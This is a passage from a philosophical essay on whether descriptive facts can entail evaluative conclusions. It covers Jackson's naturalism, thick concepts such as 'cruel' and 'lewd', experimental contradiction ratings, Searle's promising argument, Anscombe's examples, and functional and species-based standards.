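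The comparison with water supports Jackson's view less than it supports other naturalists' views. Stratton-Lake points out that chemists examined samples of water and found what they had in common before they knew that "water" and "H2O" apply to the same things in every possible world. Jackson starts from coextension, which he gets by stringing descriptions together. Nobody who follows him has examined wrong acts and found something they share, and whether there is any descriptive pattern to find is a separate question. Stratton-Lake also argues that even if "wrong" and the long predicate name one property, it does not follow that the property is descriptive. Similarly, we can learn that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name one planet without learning what sort of planet it is.

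### Picking out wrongness without calling anything wrong

Jackson and Pettit distinguish *ascribing* a property from *denoting* it. "The property Moore most discusses in his first book" denotes goodness, but a person can use the phrase without calling anything good. Everyone can agree that descriptive phrases denote ethical properties in this way. The dispute is over whether a descriptive predicate can ascribe one. If it can, a speaker could say that the killing has the property of being wrong without using the concept of wrongness.

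Wittgenstein's book shows how wide the gap could be between fixing a value and stating it. By the rule that Prior used for tea-drinking, a reader can deduce from any sentence that either it or some other sentence is true. If the long predicate exists, she could therefore deduce by logic alone, from the book's description of the actual world, that the predicate applies to the killing. On Jackson's view, she has then deduced that the killing has the property of being wrong. But unless she also knows that the predicate covers the wrong acts and not some other set, she is no closer to saying that the killing was wrong.

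Jackson thinks that a reader who understands moral words well enough could take that last step. He treats these words like the theoretical terms of a science, which get their meaning from their place in a theory. Here the theory is "folk morality", the moral opinions that ordinary people share, and each moral word stands for whichever property fits its role there. A complete description would then entail the verdict, if entailment can rely on the meanings of words. Williamson objects that this assumes exactly one set of properties fits all the roles. If folk morality constrains the roles so loosely that some set is sure to fit, several sets may fit equally well.

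*Irreducibly Normative Properties* proposes that attributing a normative property to something necessarily involves commending or condemning it, because of the nature of the property itself. This would block Jackson's conclusion earlier in his argument. A reader can deduce that the long predicate applies to the killing without condemning anyone, so if the proposal is right, the predicate does not ascribe wrongness. Jackson's defenders have to say that the condemnation comes with the concept of wrongness rather than the property, so that someone can truly ascribe wrongness to a killing without condemning it.

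## Words that describe and evaluate at once

The word "murder", which Hume and Wittgenstein both used in their examples, may already express a judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* notes that someone who accuses a man of murder seems to be stating a fact, but by saying "murder" instead of "killing" she also seems to evaluate what he did. An author can avoid that judgement by writing "killing", but "cruel" is harder to replace, and so is "treacherous", the word used at the fourth level of the record of the stabbing.

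Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts that both describe and evaluate. His examples included treachery, brutality and courage. He called these concepts "guided by the world" because the facts determine whether they apply, and "action-guiding" because when one applies, somebody often has a reason to act.

Non-cognitivists have to explain how "thick" words can describe and evaluate at once. A. J. Ayer treated words like "hideous" and "virtue" as purely evaluative and denied that they state facts. If "murder" were purely evaluative too, no jury could find as a fact that a defendant had committed murder. Most non-cognitivists therefore say that a thick word has two parts, a description and an evaluation attached to it. Philippa Foot and John McDowell both attacked this view. Foot argued that plain facts can entail a thick judgement, and McDowell argued that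 no plain description could apply to exactly the same cases as a thick word.

### Foot on "rude"

In 1958 Foot proposed that behaviour is rude if it causes offence by indicating lack of respect. She thought it would be inconsistent to accept that a remark did this but deny that it was rude. Yet calling a remark rude condemns it, much as calling it bad does. Her argument runs:

1. The remark caused offence by indicating lack of respect.
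2. So the remark was rude.
3. So the remark was bad in a way.

If both steps hold because of what the words mean, a descriptive statement entails an evaluative one. The theorems about Hume's Law do not rule out this kind of entailment.

R. M. Hare replied in 1963 with a parallel argument about a slur. If we knew that a man was a native of Germany, Foot's reasoning would let us conclude that a contemptuous word for Germans applies to him. Since that word expresses contempt, we would then be logically required to despise him. Hare answered that people who do not share the contempt will decline to use the word and say "German" instead. He thought we could treat "rude" the same way. English has no neutral word for rudeness, but a speaker can put "rude" in scare quotes, or say it in a certain tone, to show that she is only describing.

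Slurs may not work like thick words, so later versions of the reply use "lewd" instead. If an overt sexual display is lewd by definition, and whatever is lewd is bad in a way, then nobody could consistently accept that a show is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can consistently do both.

Foot had anticipated part of this reply. Someone may dislike the word "prune" and always say "dried plum", but the fruit on her plate is still a prune. A show can likewise be lewd even if someone refuses to call it that.

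The prune example supports only the step from 1 to 2, but Foot also needs the step from 2 to 3. A person who sees nothing wrong with sexual display can say that the show is lewd but not bad, in which case the step from 2 to 3 fails. Or she can say that nothing is lewd, because nothing is bad merely for being sexually explicit, in which case the step from 1 to 2 fails. "Rude" seems to have the same problem, although more people disapprove of rudeness. A heckler who insults a dictator to his face is rude, but it is not obvious that his insult is bad in any way.

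Hare held that the evaluation belongs to the word, not to what the speaker says with it. A sentence containing "rude" would then express the same proposition as a neutral sentence that English lacks the words for. If he was right, someone who reads "the remark was rude" can infer that the writer disapproves, but the proposition contains no disapproval.

### McDowell's outsider

McDowell, writing in 1981, was interested in people who do not share the outlook behind an evaluative word. His argument is about evaluative concepts in general, and for "cruel" it goes like this:

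1. Suppose that "cruel" divides into a description, which picks out the acts, and an evaluation, which adds a negative attitude to them.
2. Then the description alone settles which acts the word applies to.
3. So an outsider who grasped the description could apply "cruel" correctly to new cases, and notice her own mistakes, without understanding why the people who use the word care about it.
4. No outsider could do this.
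5. So "cruel" does not divide in this way.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Suppose an anthropologist is trying to learn what the people of a village call chaste. She records what each woman wore, whom she spoke to and for how long. Then a widow accepts a lift home from a cousin, and the anthropologist has to guess whether the villagers will call this chaste. She will probably guess by asking herself what would worry them about the lift. Williams, who accepted McDowell's argument, thought that an anthropologist need not share the villagers' values but must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of the word.

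This is a believable account of how people learn such words, but McDowell needs to show that nobody could learn them in any other way. As the Stanford entry observes, an outsider might discover by investigation, as chemists did with water, that all the acts people call cruel share some descriptive property, even if no speaker has noticed it and it isn't part of what "cruel" means. The outsider could then apply "cruel" to new cases by looking for that property. To rule this out, McDowell has to claim that no such property exists.

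### What cruel acts have in common

*Shapelessness* is the claim that the things an evaluative word applies to share no pattern that anyone could state in descriptive words, even after investigation. It is compatible with supervenience. Jackson's long disjunction would list every possible cruel act, but the acts listed need not share such a pattern.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* reports examples from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel. Inserting a needle into a patient's spine for a medical test is painful but not cruel. Little thinks we cannot say what the cruel acts share, or why the medical test is different, without using the idea of cruelty.

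Defining cruelty as causing suffering while being indifferent to it is too broad. A doctor who feels nothing for her patient can perform a spinal tap well, and the procedure is not cruel. Adding that the suffering must be needless gets much closer, but "needless" here means something like "not justified by any good that it serves", which is an evaluation.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected to shapelessness, the idea that the acts a word like "cruel" applies to have no descriptive pattern in common. Children learn such a word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to cases they have never met. The three philosophers argued that children could not do this unless the examples shared something the children pick up. Without a shared pattern, they argued, it would be a mystery how anyone learns the word, or what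 two people who use it could be agreeing about.

A defender of shapelessness can answer that the acts have cruelty in common, and that children learn to recognise it. This alone explains little, because a child has to recognise cruelty from what she can see and hear. But she also has feelings about what she sees. If she minds when others suffer, a kick and a missing invitation may upset her in a similar way, although they look nothing alike. So the objection shows that learners respond to something in the cases, but not that anyone could describe it without mentioning the concern that makes the cases seem alike.

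What upsets people who care about suffering is a fact about people, so someone might count it as a descriptive pattern. An outsider could then study the villagers instead of the acts. But for any new case, she would have to work out how they would respond, and it is still unclear whether she could do that without imagining herself in their position.

Even if words like "cruel" are shapeless, that may have little to do with evaluation. Pekka Väyrynen points out that we may be unable to say what all instances of pain have in common, across every creature that feels it, without using the concept of pain. But "pain" is plausibly a descriptive word. If a descriptive word can be shapeless too, the shapelessness of "cruel" does not show that calling an act cruel evaluates it.

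### Analyses into parts

*Separabilists* hold that a thick word has distinct evaluative and descriptive parts. Hare's version is open to McDowell's argument, because Hare thought that a neutral description could cover exactly the same cases as the thick word. Other separabilists have avoided the argument by denying that the description settles which cases the word covers.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed two analyses of words that describe and evaluate at once in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. In one of them, calling a distribution of goods "just" means that it is good, and that it has certain features as a distribution that make any distribution with those features good. The meaning of "just" does not specify the features. An egalitarian and someone who wants rewards to match effort can therefore mean the same thing by the word while disagreeing about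 which distributions are just. An outsider who knows only that the word concerns distributions cannot predict how either will use it, because she does not know which features each of them thinks make a distribution good.

To call an act courageous is to say that it is good because the person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. Besides calling the act good, this description requires a judgement about which goods outweigh which harms. "Cruel" could have a similar structure. A cruel act might be one that is bad because it causes suffering out of proportion to any good it serves. This would explain why a spinal tap is painful but not cruel, and why descriptive words alone never quite capture the difference between cruel acts and painful ones.

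Brent Kyle, also a separabilist, treats a thick concept as a thin concept plus something that the context usually supplies, much as "ready" can mean "ready for work". His rough analysis of "courageous" is "true to a good cause despite risk". The Stanford entry objects that many reckless acts would fit this analysis.

If any of these analyses is right, McDowell's argument fails at the second step, because a thick word can have parts even though the descriptive part alone does not determine where the word applies. But Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "courageous" is a problem for anyone who hopes to use thick words neutrally. It implies that no one can decide whether an act was courageous without evaluating the act's purpose.

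*Inseparabilists* deny that thick words have separate descriptive and evaluative parts. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare the relation between "brutal" and "bad" to that between "red" and "coloured". Red is a way of being coloured, but we cannot analyse it as being coloured plus some further feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement lists several differences between the two cases. An act can be both selfish and brutal, but nothing can be both red and yellow all over. Rudeness may sometimes be neutral or even appropriate, while anything red must be coloured.

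Simon Blackburn argues that we need to separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of such words in order to criticise people's values. He says that men who call adult women "cute" are reacting with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. If we could not distinguish the appearance from the admiration, we could not say that the appearance does not deserve it. Someone who thinks the parts are inseparable can reply that "cute" implies something about appearance, even if that is not all it means, and that a critic can object to admiring women for that appearance. So such criticism requires only that the word has some descriptive implications, which almost everyone accepts.

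### The disappointing carnival

Väyrynen thinks that thick words convey evaluations but that the evaluations are not part of their meaning. His evidence comes partly from people who object to a word. Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint will be reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", to say "Isolde isn't chaste", or to ask whether Isolde is chaste. If the praise were simply part of what "Isolde is chaste" states, it should disappear when the sentence becomes a denial or a question. It persists, which suggests that speakers take the praise for granted.

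Kyle has another explanation. If "chaste" means, in part, that restraint is good, then a person who denies that restraint is good must think that nobody is chaste. She will not ask whether Isolde is chaste, because asking treats it as a real possibility. She is also reluctant to say that Isolde isn't chaste, because this suggests that Isolde is unchaste, much as "she isn't happy" usually suggests that someone is unhappy. Kyle's account fits the cases, but it needs two explanations, while Väyrynen's needs only one.

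An example from Matti Eklund is more difficult for the view that evaluation is part of the meaning of words like "lewd". A visitor says that the carnival was a lot of fun but that something was missing. She says it wasn't lewd, and she hopes it will be next year. She seems to make sense, and she is plainly not hoping for a worse carnival. Defenders of the view can answer that she is not using "lewd" literally, but the only obvious reason to think so is that a literal use would conflict with their view.

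Väyrynen argues that listeners infer the evaluation from common knowledge about who uses the word. Most people who say "lewd" disapprove of sexual display, and they mostly say it to people who do not object. The evaluation is normally "not at issue", because the speaker's main point is to describe a show, but it can become the main point if a listener challenges it. Väyrynen concludes that thick words therefore pose no threat to the distinction between "is" and "ought". If he is right, an observer who writes that a killing was treacherous has stated only a fact, though her readers will know that she disapproves.

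### Asking people whether it is a contradiction

One way to test such theories is to have a speaker use a thick word and then withdraw the evaluation. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tried this with native speakers of English and analysed the answers of 779 who had passed a short training round on what a contradiction is. In the version about cruelty, participants read that Sally had said that Amy's behaviour last week was cruel, "but by that I am not saying something negative" about it. They rated whether Sally contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

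Other participants read comparison sentences. In some, the speaker took back something she had only suggested, which should be easy. In others, she took back something her words entailed, which should be contradictory.

| What the speaker takes back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation, such as that they should buy the chocolate she has called good value | 2.70 |
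| A suggestion the words usually carry, such as that Zoe, who ate some of the cookies, did not eat them all | 3.04 |
| Praise, after a positive thick word for behaviour | 5.98 |
| Praise, after a positive thick word for character | 6.22 |
| Criticism, after a negative thick word for character | 7.21 |
| Criticism, after a negative thick word for behaviour | 7.29 |
| Something the words entail, such as that a couch is a piece of furniture | 7.33 |

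Cruel behaviour scored 8.05, the highest rating for any thick word and almost the same as the couch's 8.07. Honest behaviour scored lowest, at 5.12. Ratings for negative thick words did not differ significantly from those for entailments, but ratings for positive ones were clearly lower.

Willemsen and Reuter offer two explanations of this difference. Perhaps people can easily think of cases in which someone was too honest, or honest for the wrong reasons, but not of cases in which cruelty was good. This does not easily explain why praise was also easier to take back when the word described a person's character, since honesty is usually a good trait even if an honest remark can do harm. The other explanation is that criticism can damage a reputation, so people may be less willing to let a speaker disown it. If so, ratings for negative words partly measure disapproval of the speaker.

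A later experiment, reported in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024), made the speaker's intention more explicit. The speaker denied saying anything positive or negative and added, "I mean this in a fully neutral way." Among the 700 participants, the average contradiction rating for negative thick words was still significantly above the midpoint of the scale. For positive thick words it was 4.90, but hardly anyone chose an answer near the middle, and most either saw no contradiction at all or were certain that there was one.

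Willemsen and colleagues explain the split by what people expect of each other. We expect a minimum of honesty and friendliness, so a speaker who calls someone honest may mean only that he met the minimum, which deserves no praise. We expect no corresponding minimum of cruelty. In a follow-up, 340 participants rated negative behaviour as further from what they expected (1.66 points from the midpoint) than positive behaviour (0.91 points). This explains why "honest" can be used without praise, but the word is still not neutral, because saying that a man met a standard of decency evaluates him even if nobody would congratulate him on it.

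The difference between positive and negative words is uncertain. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found it for thin words such as "good" and "bad" as well. But *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), which studied thick words in English, Dutch and Italian, reports no reliable difference between positive and negative ones. The 2026 study included words like "smart" and "tasty", which may account for some of the disagreement. It also found that thick words behaved differently from descriptive words with equally pleasant or unpleasant associations, so a thick word seems to be more than a descriptive word with such associations.

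These results count heavily against the theory that "cruel" merely suggests a criticism in the way that "some of the cookies" suggests "not all". They do not show that the criticism is part of the word's meaning. Willemsen and Reuter note that speakers cannot easily take back what they presuppose, either. Väyrynen agrees that "she is chaste, but by that I'm not saying she is good in any way" sounds wrong, and his view allows for this. Testing his view would require asking participants about sentences like the one on the carnival. Willemsen and Reuter also left out words tied to religion or sexual morality, because many people reject the values behind them, but much of the argument is about those words.

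The scale measures more than entailment. The comparison sentence about a lake was meant to be a plain contradiction, yet it scored 6.10, lower than the score for "friendly". And if praise is easier to take back even after "good", which surely evaluates if any word does, then easy retraction cannot show that a word's meaning contains no evaluation. Nor could a survey of this kind show that cruelty is bad. If every participant had rated the sentence about cruelty at 9, we would know that English speakers condemn an act when they call it cruel, but not whether a historian who avoids the word has left out a fact.

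### Historians and the word "cruel"

The German sociologist Max Weber wanted to keep value judgements out of social science. In his chapter on Weber in *Natural Right and History* (1953), Leo Strauss argued that a scholar who followed this rule could describe everything the guards in a concentration camp visibly did, and perhaps analyse their motives, but could not speak of cruelty. Yet any reader who was not stupid, he argued, would see that the acts were cruel. Strauss thought the supposedly factual report would really be a bitter satire, written in a roundabout way to avoid a word that everyone had in mind.

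Strauss is right that such a report would convey the cruelty. But his example also suggests that leaving out the word "cruel" omits no facts, since readers can supply the word from the description. They can do this because they already care about what happens to prisoners, and so are not outsiders in McDowell's sense. A scholar who relied on their concern while refusing to use the word might be evasive, but she would not have withheld any information about the camp.

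Four reports of what happened under Nazi rule, usually attributed to Isaiah Berlin, seem to support the opposite conclusion. All four are true. The first uses the word "depopulated", and the others use "died", "killed" and "massacred". The reports are best known from Roy Bhaskar's *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979), which credits Berlin, so the attribution is second-hand. Bhaskar argued that the last report is both the most evaluative and the most accurate.

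The earlier reports do leave out facts. A country can lose its population through emigration, and people can die of disease. The reports can also mislead. Someone who says that Gerald asked three questions, when she knows that he asked four, says nothing false, but her listeners will conclude that he asked only three. A historian who writes that millions died, when she knows that other people killed them, misleads her readers in the same way.

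However, the reports become more specific as they become more evaluative, so the extra accuracy could come entirely from the detail. "Massacred" implies that the killers deliberately killed many people who could not defend themselves. A historian can say all of that without using the word. "The regime did monstrous things" is more evaluative than "killed" but much less informative. The series therefore gives historians a good reason to be specific, but it does not show that a sufficiently detailed neutral account of the killings would leave out any facts.

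In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel distinguished *characterising* judgements, which are about how far something meets a given standard, from *appraising* judgements, which are about whether it is good or bad. A physiologist who finds that an animal is anaemic is characterising it, and she can do so without judging whether anaemia is undesirable. On this distinction, a historian could report that the guards' conduct was cruel by ordinary standards without condemning it.

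A blood count can settle whether someone is anaemic without any judgement about whether anaemia is bad. Description and evaluation are harder to separate when a word's description contains an evaluation. Suppose that a soldier died holding a bridge for an army fighting a war of conquest. If Elstein and Hurka are right, a historian who calls him courageous has judged that what he died for was worth the risk, although she may be thinking of the comrades he saved rather than the conquest. She can avoid that judgement by writing that his comrades thought him courageous, but then she is reporting their opinion rather than describing him.

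If Väyrynen is right, Nagel's historian can call the guards cruel and state only a fact. Her readers will still assume that she condemns the guards, and the rating of 8.05 suggests that most of them would find a footnote denying it contradictory. Reports of other people's judgements do not cause this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement notes, "Pam said that Madonna's show is lewd" does not convey whether the speaker disapproves of the show. A historian can therefore describe a society's values in its own vocabulary, as long as she attributes the words to the people who used them.

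Hilary Putnam thought that words like "cruel" make any sharp division between fact and value untenable. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he pointed out that a historian may write that a king was exceptionally cruel, or that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions. In the second case, the word helps to explain the rebellions. A historian using only neutral terms could list the floggings, the hostages and the seizure of grain, and might include every fact about each incident. But the list would not show what the incidents had in common that made people rebel, and if cruelty is shapeless, no neutral phrase can describe that common feature.

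A historian could write that people rebelled because they believed the regime was cruel. That explains many rebellions, but cruelty can also affect people who don't recognise it. A child whose guardians treat him cruelly may grow up unable to trust anyone, without ever having thought of them as cruel. The historian may have no better word than "cruelty" for what such children have in common. This doesn't show that she must evaluate anything to state the fact, because "pain" may be just as hard to replace, and using it need not express an evaluation. Putnam's examples show that a historian who avoids thick words may be unable to state a general fact, even if she has recorded every incident in full. Whether she condemns the regime by stating that fact depends on whether condemnation is part of the meaning of "cruel", which neither his examples nor the experiments settle.

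## Descriptions that carry a standard, from promises to species

A historian can write that a king promised to spare the people of a town and then hanged them, without using any word like "cruel". Yet anyone who accepts her sentence seems committed to thinking that the king did something he shouldn't have. The words "watch" and "wolf" may also imply a standard. Someone who knows what a watch is can infer that a watch is bad if it loses an hour a day, and some philosophers think that someone who knows how wolves live can recognise a defective wolf. If these inferences are sound, some factual descriptions carry a standard. But the standard might give only relative value, which Wittgenstein thought a person could dismiss by not caring about it.

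### Jones and the five dollars

John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, begins with a report of what a man said and ends with what he ought to do:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith the money.
3. In doing so, Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

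Searle adds premises so that each line entails the next, and he argues that none of these added premises is evaluative.

| Step | What Searle adds | Why he thinks it is not evaluative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Under certain conditions, anyone who says these words promises to pay. Those conditions hold. | The first is a fact about English, and the second is an ordinary empirical fact. |
| 2 to 3 | To promise is to place oneself under an obligation. | It is true by definition. |
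| 3 to 4 | People who place themselves under an obligation are under it, other things being equal. Other things are equal. | The first is a tautology. The second needs no evaluation if nobody can give a reason to the contrary. |
| 4 to 5 | People ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, other things being equal. Other things are equal. | The reasons are the same as for the step from 3 to 4. |

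The first step requires that Jones and Smith be conscious and speak English, and that Jones not be joking, acting in a play, drugged or hypnotised.

The phrase "other things being equal" might hide a value judgement. Searle replies that people have to evaluate something only if there is a reason for Jones not to pay. If the promised act were wrong, for example, they would have to weigh that against the promise. Often there is no such reason, and then the fact that Jones promised is enough to show that he ought to pay. But "there is no reason for Jones not to pay" is a claim about reasons, so it is normative even when it is obviously true. Searle's better answer is to move "other things being equal" into the conclusion. "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" still contains an "ought", and deriving it no longer requires the premise that other things are equal.

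Searle stresses that this "ought" does not depend on what Jones wants. The conclusion is that Jones ought to pay whether or not he wants Smith to trust him. So if the derivation works, it seems to establish more than relative value.

One might object that the argument relies on a moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle thinks this principle is true by definition, like "triangles have three sides", because a promise is an obligation and an obligation is something one ought to fulfil. In his view, people overlook this because they confuse the question of whether one ought to keep a promise, which is settled within the institution of promising, with the open question of whether we should have that institution at all.

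Searle also considers an anthropologist studying the Anglo-Saxons. She could go through all five lines and conclude only that, *according to the Anglo-Saxons*, Jones ought to pay. Searle agrees that one can read the lines as reports of other people's views, but says that the argument is also valid when read literally. The theorems about Hume's Law cannot refute him, because his argument relies on the meaning of "promise" as well as logical form.

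### Hare and the rules of baseball

In *Gra w obiecywanie*, the Polish translation of a 1964 article, R. M. Hare (1984) locates the moral premise between lines 1 and 3. He compares promising with baseball. A player is out under certain conditions, which Hare labels E because he doesn't know the rules. Being out includes being obliged to leave the field, so any player who meets conditions E is obliged to leave it.

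Hare thinks "such a player is obliged to leave" is true by definition only if we add "according to the rules of baseball". Without those words, the sentence is a rule about what players must do, and nobody can obey it just by talking correctly about baseball.

Searle's first two steps likewise combine into the principle that saying "I hereby promise" under the right conditions places the speaker under an obligation. Hare argues that this cannot be true by definition, because "promise" would need two meanings. If promising is just saying certain words under certain conditions, then Jones promised, but it does not follow that he has an obligation. If promising is undertaking an obligation, then anyone who promises has one, but it is no longer just a fact about English that Jones promised.

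To show what else the principle needs, Hare imagines a society in which nobody can create an obligation by speaking. People there have other obligations, such as feeding the children they decide to have. An inventive person suggests that they start saying "I hereby undertake an obligation", but the others do not see how saying this could oblige anyone to do anything. He has to persuade them to accept the principle that people must do what they say they will do when they use these words. Once they accept it, they have to do things they did not have to do before, so they have adopted more than a new way of talking.

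Searle could answer that this principle gives "promise" its meaning, so nobody can say that Jones promised without accepting it. Hare replies that a word like "promise" has a use as long as *enough* people accept the principle. Others can then use the word without accepting the principle, as an anarchist uses "property". Someone who hates fox-hunting might join a hunt and learn the jargon in order to help the fox escape. He breaks the rules of hunting, but he does not contradict himself. Hare thinks that a politician who makes promises while privately believing that no promise is binding doesn't contradict himself either.

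Hare seems right that the politician is consistent, but most people would think that the politician wrongs those he deceives, while the fox's friend may wrong nobody. Hare can explain the difference because he thinks that breaking a promise is a particularly serious kind of deception, and that he could not accept a principle that allowed people to deceive him in this way. On this view, breaking a promise is wrong because of what it does to the other person, and calling it a promise does not settle whether breaking it is wrong.

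Promises to do terrible things also support Hare's view. Suppose a gang member promises to kill a witness. Searle can say that other things are not equal, because the wrongness of the killing outweighs the obligation. But many people would say that the gang member has no obligation to kill anyone, not even an outweighed one. If they are right, whether saying the words creates an obligation depends partly on whether the promised act is permissible. Searle would then have to add a moral condition to his list, which already includes being awake and speaking English.

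These objections still allow the weaker conclusion that Jones has an obligation *by the rules of promising*, but Searle wanted more than that. *The Varieties of Normativity* compares his derivation to an answer that the philosopher D. D. Raphael discusses, that citizens must obey the law because it imposes legal obligations. Raphael thinks this answer is correct but tells us virtually nothing, like Hamlet's reply of "Words, words, words" when Polonius asks what he is reading.

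Adolf Reinach, an early phenomenologist, offered a way to defend the stronger conclusion. As *An Essay on Material Necessity* explains, Reinach thought that promises necessarily create obligations, that this is neither a definition nor a rule people made, and that we know it without observation. In that case, the fact that Jones promised would fix his obligation even if it did not entail that obligation. This would be more than relative value, but followers of Hume doubt that anyone has this kind of knowledge. Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, are more sympathetic to Searle's approach and argue that his reply to Moore in *Speech Acts* was better than its reputation.

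### Potatoes, pumps and shopping lists

Anscombe had raised a similar problem six years before Searle, using the example of a grocer who delivers potatoes to her. She imagines using Hume's reasoning to tell him that truth concerns either relations of ideas or matters of fact, so he must not infer from having delivered the potatoes that she "owes" him for them. This is plainly a bad reason not to pay him. If it worked, it would also prevent him from saying that he had supplied her, since delivering potatoes does not entail supplying them either.

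Anscombe fills the gap by appealing to normal circumstances. "He had potatoes brought to my house and left there" does not entail that the potatoes came into her possession, but it does if we add that the circumstances were normal for being supplied with goods. When she says that he supplied her, she relies on the circumstances being normal without asserting that they were. If someone asks her to justify what she said, she only needs to cite the delivery.

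Her "normal circumstances" are easier to defend as factual than Searle's "other things being equal", because they exclude less. If she lost everything and went to prison, she would be unable to pay, but she would still owe the money. She would also still owe it if she needed the money for her child's medicine, although in that case perhaps she ought not to pay the grocer this week. Checking that a delivery was not part of a film does not require weighing reasons for and against paying. So the facts of the delivery, in normal circumstances and in a society with shops, can establish a debt, but not what she ought to do about it, all things considered. Searle's fourth line is more secure than his fifth for the same reason, provided that "obligation" means something like a debt.

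Anscombe had already discussed descriptions of actions in *Intention* (1957). In her example, a man is moving his arm up and down, which works a pump and fills the water tank of a house. Someone has poisoned the well, as the man knows, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe counts this as one action with four descriptions, each of which takes in more of the surroundings than the one before. He may also be making the pump click out a rhythm, but he is not trying to. We can find out under which descriptions the action is intentional by asking him why he is moving his arm, why he is pumping, and so on.

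On this view, "He is poisoning them" describes what he is doing just as much as a record of his arm's movements does, and is not an interpretation added to that record. Similarly, in the killing of the guest, "his hand closed on a knife" and "he killed his friend" belong to descriptions of a single act.

A description of an intention also specifies what would count as failing. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man goes round a shop with a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything he buys. If the man's list has "butter" on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he bought. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. The two lists could contain the same words, but only the man's list sets a standard for what he does.

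"He meant to buy butter" and "he bought margarine" are both factual statements, and together they entail that he got something wrong. But he got it wrong only relative to his own intention, which is the simplest kind of relative value. A poisoner whose pump jams has also failed by the standard of his own intention, but nobody has to regret that failure.

### Bad watches and sea-captains

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that facts can entail values, using functional words such as "watch", which we cannot understand without knowing what the thing is for. If a watch keeps time very badly and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it follows that it is a bad watch. Someone who accepted this description but called it an excellent watch would not know what a watch is. If she bought it for its silver case, it was a good purchase but still a bad watch.

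Here a fact does seem to entail an evaluation through the meanings of words. This shows that Hume's Law fails if we extend it from "ought" to every use of "good" and "bad". But Wittgenstein had already said that judgements of this kind are statements of fact, and they leave open whether it matters that the thing does its job. For example, a land mine that never explodes is a bad land mine, but its failure is good for the people who walk over it.

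MacIntyre also reports an example from Prior in which the word describes a person. From "he is a sea-captain", Prior inferred that "he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do". The inference is valid, but only because the conclusion has so little content. "He is a burglar, so he ought to do whatever a burglar ought to do" is just as valid. Both conclusions would be true even if neither role had any duties.

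A more useful inference would give the captain a specific duty, such as looking after his passengers. That might follow if a captain is by definition responsible for a ship and the people on it. A captain who left his passengers to drown would then be a bad captain, and he could not excuse himself by saying that he had never wanted to be a good one, so this looks like more than relative value. But suppose the captain of a slave ship runs it aground on purpose so that the captives can escape. He is a terrible captain by the standards of the men who hired him, yet he has done the right thing. The captain who abandoned his passengers did wrong because people had trusted him with their lives, and this would be just as true if we called him something else.

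### What a heart is for

Watches have a function because people made them for a purpose. Nobody made hearts, but they also seem to have a function, which is to pump blood. Hearts make a thumping noise too, and we need to explain why making it is not their function.

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a part's function depends on its history, and Ruth Millikan developed a different form of this theory in the 1980s. On her version, roughly, a part's function is whatever it did in earlier generations that explains why organisms still have it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the noise their hearts made had no effect on this. So hearts exist today because they pump, and pumping is their function.

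This definition contains no evaluative words, but it allows for failure. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what ancestral hearts did, not on what it can do. A definition based on what most hearts do would give the wrong result if a disease damaged most of the hearts in the world, because a damaged heart would then count as normal.

It is less clear that such a history supplies a standard rather than just a cause. "Hearts exist because they pump" gives only a cause. "This heart is failing" sounds like a criticism, but if "failing" just means "not doing what explains why there are hearts", calling it a failure adds nothing to the history. We can use the history as a standard, just as a running club can use a time, but the history does not make meeting that standard worthwhile.

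A selected function is not always good for the organism, and something can be good for an organism without having a selected function. Some fruit flies carry a set of genes that biologists call Segregation Distorter, which spreads in males by disabling many of the sperm that do not carry it. Disabling sperm is therefore its function on this theory, even though it tends to make the fly less fertile. It would be strange to say that the fly was better off because the genes were working properly. If a freak accident produced an exact copy of a healthy human heart, the copy would have no function on this theory because it had no ancestors, but a patient who received it in a transplant would be as well off as with any other heart.

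### The umbrella jelly and the wolf

Another approach starts from the kind of living thing something is. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2, "Good Roots and Good Wolves"*, R. M. Hare denied that "horse" is a functional word like "screwdriver". A horse can be good for riding, but that is goodness for our purposes. His son John Hare replies that horses might still have a goodness of their own. Philippa Foot thought they do, and based her account on Michael Thompson's work.

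In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson (2007) describes a naturalist who finds an odd jellyfish on a distant reef. It has too many mouths, its tentacles are too short, and its body spreads out like an umbrella. She takes it for a deformed member of a species she knows, the cross jelly. Then she finds that this reef and another many miles to the south are full of jellyfish like it. She realises that she has discovered a new species, and that her first specimen was healthy apart from a few broken tentacles. She had thought it deformed because she was judging it by the standard for a different species.

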